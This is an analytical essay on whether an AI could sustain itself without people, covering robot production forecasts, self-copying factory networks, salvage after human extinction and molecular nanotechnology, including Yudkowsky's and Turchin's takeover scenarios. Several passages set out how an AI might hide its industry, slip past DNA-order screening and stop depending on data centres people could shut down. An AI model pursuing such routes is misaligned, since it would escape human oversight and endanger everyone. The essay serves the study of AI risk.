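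Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the paper a rough note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. Forethought expects the process to begin after AI has automated much intellectual work, and to move more slowly than that automation. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

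### Workers directed by AI

In the first stage, workers carry phones or other sensors, and an AI watches what they do and advises them. It also reorganises factories and coordinates people on complicated projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and the manual workforce might double as people leave office jobs that AI can do. These guesses multiply to a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds to ten.

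Some evidence supports the first two figures. Studies suggest the best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But a top firm may be ahead partly because it has better workers or machines, so multiplying the figures probably counts some of the same advantage twice. Someone who assembles motors twice as fast also needs twice as many parts. A tenfold gain therefore seems optimistic, although even a threefold gain would be enormous.

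In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said that a company that had built a superintelligence would probably buy car factories or partner with their owners, because robots and cars need similar components and materials. The company would pay millions of people to work for it. They would not need to know about construction, because the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. They would build humanoid robots, mining robots, construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment, which would then help to build more factories.

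Kokotajlo compares this to a wartime economy. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan in 1941 and reached its goal of about one aircraft an hour in 1944. It needed about three years even with experienced engineers, government money and an existing bomber design, though a superintelligence might do better.

Tesla has already begun a small conversion of this kind, and its experience so far suggests that converting a car factory is easier than making a robot worth buying. According to *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, in the Argentine regional newspaper La Opinión, the company stopped making two of its car models and turned their assembly areas into production lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has set a target of 20,000 robots a week by late 2027, or about a million a year, but he also warned investors that growth would be slow and that reliability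 was still a central obstacle. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla is keeping the robots built in 2026 in-house for testing and data collection, though customers might receive some in 2027.

Cotra expects a similar process. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that AI systems would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots. Perhaps within a year or two, those robots could run the chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. She thinks AI systems would pursue this whether they had taken control or people were still in charge.

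### Factories that copy themselves together

Forethought expects a collection of factories to make parts for machines, which would make parts for other machines, until the collection as a whole could reproduce everything in it. It doubts that any single robot could copy itself. The self-replicating system would then be an entire industry spread over many sites, which would not have to fit into a spacecraft.

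The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. If robots could do all physical work and AI could direct them cheaply, Forethought thinks the first doubling might take about a year with today's physical technology, though it also gives an estimate of "a few years" in an appendix.

One of its calculations compares what factories own with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers had physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value they added that year, so they would need about two years to produce equipment worth as much as their own. Forethought thinks better direction by AI could cut that time by a factor of two to four. The calculation leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that manufacturers depend on. It also assumes that every factory could make industrial equipment, though many make products like breakfast cereal.

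Forethought also estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost, and replacing human designers and managers with AI would lower it. Forethought again arrives at about a year. The estimate assumes that robots can already do everything a labourer can, which sceptics dispute.

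Growth could also speed up as people and machines learnt to make robots more cheaply. Forethought thinks the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose that this takes three doublings, as it might if robots improved at the same rate as the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. But if the pattern continued forever, the total time would be

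3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

and the number of robots would be infinite. Real growth would have to slow down before then. Forethought warns that a single type of machine whose cost fell more slowly could hold back all the others, and chipmaking equipment seems a likely candidate.

Kokotajlo argues that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass already does. This is reasonable evidence that the laws of physics allow such growth. But grass grows at ordinary temperatures from water, air and a little soil, and needs no steelworks, so its growth rate offers little guidance on how fast steel machines could multiply.

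### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

An industry might run badly without people long before it ran well. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by asking what would happen to a sector's output if nobody could work in it:

- Adequacy: machines can produce something without people, even if output falls catastrophically.
- Parity: removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing all the people.
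- Supremacy: removing the people would raise output, because they only get in the way.

No major sector has reached adequacy. Cotra gives the example of farming, where output would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but by 100% without people, because tractors do not farm by themselves. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person cannot improve a chess program's play by changing its moves.

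The most important sector here is what Cotra calls AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else AI systems need to run. Adequacy in AI production is almost, but not quite, self-sufficiency. A factory that ran alone for two years and then stopped for lack of bearings would have met the definition of adequacy for a while, but it could not sustain an AI indefinitely.

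An AI that could barely make chips might survive by shrinking. The fleet of a million chips in the earlier example needs about 167,000 new ones a year. If machines working alone could make only 10,000, and chips still lasted six years on average, the fleet would shrink towards

10,000 × 6 = 60,000 chips

and then stay at about that size. The AI would have lost 94% of its computing power, but it could keep going if it could also maintain everything else it needed.

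Cotra points out that it may be hard to tell when machines reach adequacy, because nobody would hand a job over to machines that could barely do it. This makes the testing problem Heninger described harder for people as well as the AI. The AI's reason to keep human workers alive could disappear before anyone noticed.

She thinks AI research may be very close to adequacy, and expects it to reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, automating AI production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough robots. Lee expects that last step to take decades.

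### Forecasts of ten years and fifty

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) called the milestone plausible within five to ten years. In the later conversation in Asterisk, she thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee bases his forecast largely on machines he has reported on. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where the company Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects them to take years to replace most ordinary taxis. He thinks the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person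 is still a long way off, and that getting from there to at least 100 million cheap, easily repaired ones would take another 10 to 20 years.

Cotra replies that companies already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. She thinks poor control software limits these robots more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. She also expects AI to become much more intelligent, and companies to automate physical and intellectual work at the same time. Her forecast doesn't depend entirely on robot factories, because she thinks a very capable AI might develop small, partly biological machines instead.

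Neither forecast comes from a detailed model, but Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work. Cotra would pay particular attention to their hands, and Lee to what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

### Hands, repairs and the last 1% of the work

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gives detailed reasons to doubt that robots will soon have dexterous hands. He calls the expectation that humanoids will take over people's manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Robot arms could stack blocks by 1961, but most still grip things with two parallel jaws or a suction cup. He says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use.

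Touch is a large part of the problem. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Figure and Tesla, two American makers of humanoid robots, train them mainly on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. Brooks quotes a colleague's guess that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which would be good enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise to fit a bearing.

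Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. He also expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. His case is therefore stronger against robots that directly replace human workers than against automated industry in general. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions another reply, that robots might combine pressure sensors with other kinds, just as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

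Some recent results favour Cotra. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's claim that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without its data on human behaviour. That suggests better training can help a lot. However, the tasks were tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, which mostly require little force or precision, so the result is also consistent with Brooks's view.

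Robot hands are improving too. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new hand that can sense touch over its whole surface, and says its maker has produced more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. Nobody seems to have shown independently that such a hand can survive years of factory work.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots that load car parts at a Chinese bearing maker. They needed about 15,000 rounds of practice to learn to grip the parts steadily, and now succeed more than 98% of the time. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year they handled over 60,000 parts. If each part needed one load, one skilled worker could have loaded that many in about 250 hours, or just over six 40-hour weeks. According to the article, humanoids are not expected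 to take on welding, painting or wiring in car factories for at least eight years.

Lee worries even more about durability. A person can work for decades and heals after cutting a finger, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless to most businesses. He accepts that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps by fitting bigger knobs, but the robots would still have to be cheap and reliable.

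The last obstacle is the small share of each job that Lee expects companies to leave to people. At the Chinese bearing maker, a 2% failure rate over 60,000 parts would mean 1,200 failures for someone to handle. Without people, an AI would have to handle all of these itself, along with rare breakdowns for which it had little training data.

### How quickly the numbers could grow

Estimates of how many humanoid robots exist vary widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives more than twice the figure in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The lower figure comes from an industry federation that leaves out consumer and military robots. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 worldwide, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid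 factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

Whichever count is right, the numbers are growing fast. By Counterpoint's figures, manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. But in the first half of 2026, only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, while more than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting data. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

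In one of the larger industrial plans, the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. Lee treats humanoids as an early warning. If companies automate heavily but buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role.

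Cotra asked him whether, if robots were as capable as people and production doubled every year, it would be right to extrapolate. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts. Suppose that companies make 10,000 capable robots in the first year and that none wears out. If output doubles every year, the total after n years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1),

and if it triples, the total is

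10,000 × (3ⁿ − 1) / 2.

The table shows when the total would pass 100 million, the lower of the figures Lee mentioned. Nobody has shown that an AI would need exactly this many.

| Growth in yearly output | Total passes 100 million in | Total by then | Made in that year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | Year 25 | 140 million | 41 million |
| Doubles every year | Year 14 | 164 million | 82 million |
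| Triples every year | Year 10 | 295 million | 197 million |

The growth rate alone could therefore explain much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. According to Forethought, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. At that rate, the 100-million mark would be reached in year 25. Humanoid production is currently growing faster. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which would mean doubling every year from Counterpoint's figure for 2025.

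Demand might not limit production, since Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect nearly unlimited demand for robots that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost. But 82 million robots a year is almost as many as the cars and trucks the world now makes annually, so Kokotajlo's converted factories would be very useful. The example also begins with robots as capable as people, which don't exist yet.

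Wear would matter less during rapid growth than after it. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted only a year, the number in working order would pass 100 million in year 15 instead of year 14. Once growth stopped, the factories would have to make 100 million replacements a year to keep 100 million robots running, or 10 million if each robot lasted ten years. If each robot broke down once a week, the repair shops would have to make 5.2 billion repairs a year.

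### Rebuilding from what people leave behind

An AI might need far fewer robots at first if it could keep its machines running with salvaged parts and existing stocks instead of making new ones from ore. People who debate AI risk disagree about how much an AI could do this way. Those who think it could work imagine that everyone dies at once and an AI as clever as John von Neumann is left running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it steers remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts.

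The supplies would be plentiful. Solar panels can last for 30 years, and there are usable chips in homes and many more in data centres. Robots that students have built for only about $20,000 can already cook a meal when a person steers them remotely. This is also some evidence for Cotra's view that software limits robots more than their bodies do.

Critics reply that the machines an AI would scavenge depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The electric grid would fail within days, and without power the AI couldn't repair anything. One critic guessed that an AI in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to start producing robots, because it would have little computing power and few easily accessible resources.

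The objection about the grid does not apply to solar panels that work without it. The critic who raised it conceded this and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains slowly and painfully. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a competent electrician could rewire them and add batteries. A panel rated at 400 watts might average about 60 watts over a year. An H100 chip drawing 700 watts would need about twelve panels, roughly the number on the roof of one house, plus more for cooling and the robots.

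One chip may not be enough. Today's largest models run across several chips at once, and no one has shown that any of them could rebuild an industry. If an AI capable enough to do so needed a whole data centre, it would need thousands of solar panels and would have to wire them up before the backup generators ran out of fuel. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how efficient a future AI would be. If people survived, they might also smash the panels.

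Salvage would spare the AI much of the early work that a self-replicating probe has to do. The AI would not have to find, mine or smelt ore, because cities are full of refined steel, aluminium and copper. The lunar factory would have to process huge amounts of soil to get a little copper, whereas a robot on Earth could strip it out of a wall. The AI also would not need to make its own chips at the start.

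The AI would eventually have to make new chips, however, along with batteries, solar panels and bearings. If it collected 100 million chips and ran them all, with the same average life of six years, only about 24,000 would still work after 50 years. Salvage would supply materials and delay the need to make new parts, but the AI would still need some kind of chip factory to turn dead chips into working ones.

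The factory might be simpler than today's. Supporters of the salvage argument suggest drawing the circuits with beams of electrons. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines and are far easier to build, but they are extremely slow because they trace a pattern bit by bit. A company that used them for mass production would go bankrupt, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them and accept the slow output. The AI would still need very pure silicon, speciality chemicals, equipment for dozens of other steps, and the tacit knowledge to make it all work together.

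## Molecular machines as a way round heavy industry

Some writers think an AI could use molecular nanotechnology instead of chip factories, mines and humanoid robots. The proposed machines would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. If such machines worked, an AI could grow an industry from a microscopic sample.

The raw materials would be easy to get. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk and would run mainly on simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane, plus traces of a few other elements. The simplest lunar factory, by contrast, needs 18 elements. A replicator that took carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air wouldn't need a gas supply.

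K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to develop the idea, expected the machines to work very fast. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists his estimates from 1992, including one for a production system that doubles its own equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, a kilogram of machinery would become a million tonnes after 30 doublings, in three and a half days, although materials, power or cooling would probably run short first. Drexler also estimated that molecular computers could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, very roughly 7,000 times the figure for an H100 chip.

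A desktop factory would still need people to supply gas, electricity and cooling. An AI that owned one would have to use it to make solar panels, pumps and much else before it could do without people. Drexler thinks the evidence for such factories is better than the evidence for the tiny roaming assemblers he described in 1986. But an AI that wanted to kill everyone suddenly would need something more like the roaming assemblers.

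### Why sudden extinction seems to need them

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim of this sort in his post "AGI Ruin" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He argued that a sufficiently capable AI with even a modest way of affecting the world could easily gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. In his example, the AI designs proteins, orders them from a commercial laboratory and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular factory, which builds better machines out of stronger materials. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) quotes his passage on these machines, which "replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). In the scenario, they spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

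Yudkowsky agrees with the industrial sceptics that an AI would need its own manufacturing before it killed everyone. For this reason, he has said that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, which needs replicators that can do the workforce's jobs as well as kill people.

Turchin's post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, which also sets out the slower route through robots, gives five reasons why sudden extinction seems to need this technology:

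1. Concealment: people would see an ordinary robotic industry and could attack it before the AI had finished it.
2. Speed of killing: if everyone dies at once, nobody has time to retaliate.
3. Independence: the machines need no human workers, and an AI that runs on them no longer depends on a few data centres that people could bomb or switch off.
4. Fast construction: Turchin suggests a few weeks to obtain the DNA and a few days for the first machines to multiply, which would put the first AI far ahead of its rivals.
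5. Computing power: molecular computers would outperform chips, and without that advantage the AI would soon face others as intelligent as itself.

Of the five reasons, only independence directly concerns whether the AI could survive without people. The other four would help it win or avoid a conflict, and they matter less if nobody is resisting. If companies had openly automated the whole economy, for example, the AI would not have to hide its industry or build it in a few weeks. Turchin lists a fully robotised world, with a robot in every home, as one of the few alternatives. The fifth reason is also slightly circular because, as Turchin acknowledges, the AI must already be mildly superintelligent to design the first machines.

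Turchin points out that each advantage gives defenders something to attack. People could close the laboratories that synthesise DNA, or develop ways to detect molecular machines. Fast construction looks especially easy to disrupt because it depends on companies filling the AI's orders. Many already check orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, though a completely new protein might not match any of them.

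### Drexler and Smalley

Physicists and chemists have argued for decades about whether such machines could work. Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. Baum (2003) introduces four letters between them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley had earlier argued that a machine building things atom by atom would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would also be made of atoms, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and the bonds would then form by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes work without fingers, and so do ribosomes,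 the parts of a cell that assemble proteins.

Smalley then asked what sort of chemistry Drexler had in mind. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He argued that a machine that depended on water would share the limits and vulnerabilities of living things, while a dry machine would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

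Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, instead of leaving them to collide at random in a liquid. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules involved would never meet. He calculated that, with suitable ingredients, each device could carry out around a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but expected it to be the wrong one most of the time. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably very short.

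Drexler seems to have won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley later made a better objection, that keeping the wrong molecules apart doesn't guarantee that the right ones will bond correctly when they meet. But he did not show that too few reactions would work, and a factory might need only a modest number of reliable ones. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

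Later reviews did not settle whether such machines are possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet predict how fast such systems would run, how often they would make mistakes or what they could build. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence that the machines were possible, but Open Philanthropy notes that the Society's report gave the subject only a couple of pages and cited few sources. Most of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle.

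### What laboratories have built

The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, investigated how far researchers had got. Yudkowsky has called his replicators "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have coined in 2021. The phrase refers loosely to a real research programme, in which the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, hoped to build things from diamond by pressing molecules into place. The group planned to complete the early stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

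The researchers began with the task of placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaving them there. As titotal explains, a tool cannot grip a pair of atoms by friction, so it has to bond to them and then break the bond. This is like laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and tearing your hand away. In the simulations, the pair tended to come away with the tool. A tip containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. Tools could also fuse if they touched. In a later paper, the group claimed that the germanium tip succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

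Only one experimental team joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that his group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, they could not have known whether they had placed any atoms successfully. They moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon on diamond.

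Other work at this scale has gone better. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. Chemists have made molecular "cars" that move at up to 300 nanometres an hour, so crossing the width of a finger would take about eight years. A British team built a molecular arm, powered by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere. Researchers have also folded DNA into a small robot that targeted tumours in mice. People made these devices with ordinary laboratory equipment, and none of them can build a copy of itself. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a microscope's probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure from atoms.

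In titotal's estimate, nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and that missed date is some reason for caution about optimistic forecasts. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) say the field is still at an early stage and complain that old, speculative papers dominate its literature.

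Some readers objected that the post had little to do with AI risk because it described the difficulties of human researchers, not what a superintelligence could do. That is a reasonable criticism of applying the 60-year estimate to a superintelligence. But the human record is the only detailed evidence about which problems arise, and an AI would have to solve them too. Another reader took "diamondoid bacteria" to mean any organism that combines biology with deliberate engineering. On that reading, the failure of one diamond project would be weak evidence about whether the idea can work.

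### What living cells prove

Living cells show that small machines can copy themselves from common materials. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses algae as its main example. An alga is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Ribosomes in algae and other cells assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, and some proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood.

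Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than biology. Proteins fold into shape under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think evolution favoured proteins partly because a small mutation often produces something that still works. Each evolutionary step must also be useful, and half a manipulator arm would not be useful. An engineer can plan the whole arm and use stronger materials from the start. Engineering has already surpassed biology in some respects. Aircraft, for example, can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as those the strongest birds can carry.

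The argument is convincing about replication but much weaker about self-sufficiency, because no known cell makes anything like a modern computer. Turchin thinks an AI could program organisms to do physical tasks but could not move its own computation into them. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could repurpose algae to build it new computers, though nobody has shown how to do this.

Cells also have practical limits that a replicator might share. Algae need water, as well as phosphorus and iron, which they can't get in useful amounts from clean air. Other organisms also eat them. A dry machine with diamond parts might escape these limits, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation by Freitas in which airborne replicators multiply fast enough to darken the sky in under three days. But the calculation assumes that working replicators already exist. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy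 interviewed, finds it completely unclear how to get from soft biological machines to hard ones, although he couldn't rule it out. Titotal also questions whether a wobbly biological robot would hold a tool any more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does.

### Thinking time and waiting time

An AI could design these machines quickly if it could predict how they would behave. The equations of quantum mechanics describe the necessary chemistry, but titotal points out that nobody can solve them exactly for systems of useful size. Even with approximations, a high-quality simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Researchers then have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A program can learn Go by playing huge numbers of games against itself, but an AI could not repeat laboratory work nearly that fast.

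One reader replied that predicting how proteins fold is also very hard in theory, yet AI systems now do it well. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned useful shortcuts without solving the underlying equations, which is a strong reason to doubt that difficult equations settle the question. However, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for dry molecular machines, so an AI might have to produce one.

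In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed the main obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, which begins with designed proteins. He says the chain of further developments "remains long" and runs through several generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace.

Recent results suggest that design and testing both matter. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. That is a success for design, but the researchers used a well-studied natural virus as a template and learnt which designs worked only by testing them. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tried more than 36,000 mixtures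 for making proteins outside cells and cut the cost by 40%. The laboratory could test many mixtures at once, but the model still had to wait for each round of results, and people still handled the chemicals.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the book's website, argues that a very intelligent AI could shorten the wait. It could run many tests together and analyze the complicated results afterwards. It might also replace many laboratory orders with one engineered bacterium that makes all the substances the AI wants to test. Both ideas are sensible, and human scientists already use versions of them. They help most when the experiments don't depend on each other. If each tool's design depends on how the previous one behaved, the AI has to run the experiments in order.

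A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the research would take people 60 years, that an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast, and that it can't speed up the experiments at all. If w is the share of the 60 years that goes on waiting for experiments, the AI needs

60 × (w + (1 − w) / 10,000) years.

| Share of time spent waiting | Time the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
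| 10% | 6 years |
| 1% | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 24 days |

The speed of thought hardly matters in the first three rows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the work to be mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing, which would put them near the bottom of the table. Moriarty's ten months of blurred images suggest a position nearer the top. An AI could waste less time than people do and pay for more laboratories, so the true figure might be well below the human one. But the figure would have to be around a thousandth for the AI to have a working machine within weeks.

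### Possible, designable and buildable in time

Yudkowsky's scenario requires three things to be true, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

The machines have to be physically possible. Soft replicators that live in water are possible, since cells are an example. Drexler's calculations are a serious argument that dry, diamond-like replicators are possible too, but nobody has confirmed this by experiment. Smalley's objections are a reason to doubt it, but they don't prove that such machines are impossible.

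An AI also has to be able to design molecular machines. Yudkowsky and Soares separate this from whether such machines are physically possible, and say only that their best guess is that a superintelligence could design them. Design software already exists. *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a LessWrong post about a free program that Drexler helped to launch, describes his hope that users would build up a library of components, perhaps enough for a complete factory. The post also records an obvious complaint, that there is little point in designing advanced machines that nobody can synthesise.

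Finally, the AI has to build the machines before anyone reacts. This is much harder, because every failed order and repeated experiment takes time and may attract attention. Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that a powerful version might be possible within a decade, but only with a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. That describes a large public programme rather than a secret one. If an AI tried, titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it if they looked. A superintelligence might find a quicker and quieter way, but there's no evidence yet of what that would be.

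One reader of titotal's post thought easy nanotechnology was essential to the story in which everyone dies without warning, but not to the idea that AI could defeat humanity. That seems right. Yudkowsky and Soares say their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to their case, and their story about Sable doesn't use a general ability to build things atom by atom. Drexler now treats molecular machines as secondary, because he expects ordinary progress in robotics and automated production to have broadly similar effects. That route would be slower for an AI and much harder to hide.

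## Who has to prove what: how each side describes the other's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares can give up molecular nanotechnology and keep their conclusion, which many sceptics find exasperating. If somebody shows that one method of killing everyone would fail, a believer can answer that a superintelligence would use another. Sceptics call this filling an engineering gap with unlimited intelligence. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that people describe general intelligence as an "omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power". Believers complain that sceptics find fault with the least plausible step in one scenario and then declare AI safe.

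Both complaints are often fair. The same essay quotes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, who said in 2019 that the case for AI catastrophe relied heavily on toy thought experiments. He also said that hardly any sceptical experts had written down, point by point, where they thought it went wrong.

### Hotz and Yudkowsky

Both complaints came up in August 2023, when Yudkowsky debated George Hotz on YouTube. Hotz is a programmer who became famous for hacking the iPhone and later founded companies working on self-driving cars and AI software. He accepted at the start that an AI might improve itself and that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. But he did not believe that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become capable enough to kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

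Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not have to improve that fast, only become sufficiently more capable than people. He asked Hotz how big a gap in ability he would consider fatal. Hotz wanted to know how an AI would get from a data centre to killing everyone. Both questions were reasonable, but neither man got much of an answer.

When they returned to nanobots, Hotz said designing them was a very hard search problem. Yudkowsky kept asking why, and they repeated themselves without settling it. Yudkowsky said his case didn't need nanobots, so people could ignore them if they liked, though he did expect a superintelligence to use them. Hotz also called self-replicating machines a pipe dream. Yudkowsky pointed to bacteria as a counterexample, and added that a superintelligence would obviously not keep using silicon. Hotz thought this was crazy, though if it worked, an AI would no longer need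 chip factories.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complains that debates like this "fail to isolate the disagreements". He wanted the debaters to take one point at a time and decide whether they had settled it before moving on. He thought Hotz had lost, partly because he found it hard to tell what Hotz was arguing.

Hotz's main argument seems to be that AI will improve slowly enough for people to adapt. To support this, Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, estimates that all the world's machines can do 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ calculations a second, and that all human brains together can do 160,000 zettaflops. The machines' combined computing power would have to double about 16 times to match that of human brains. At his rate of one doubling every four years, that would take about 65 years.

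Anyone can check an estimate like this, but it is very sensitive to its assumptions. Hotz assumes each brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Karnofsky's figure for a human-level AI. With Karnofsky's figure, the machines would catch up in about 35 years. If their computing power also doubled every year instead of every four, they would catch up in about nine.

Yudkowsky does not think the date matters much. He finds the outcome easier to predict than the timing, and he doubts that researchers would use extra time well enough to make a superintelligence safe. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's post, agrees with Hotz that timing matters but accuses him of treating our ignorance of the date as a reason to put it decades away.

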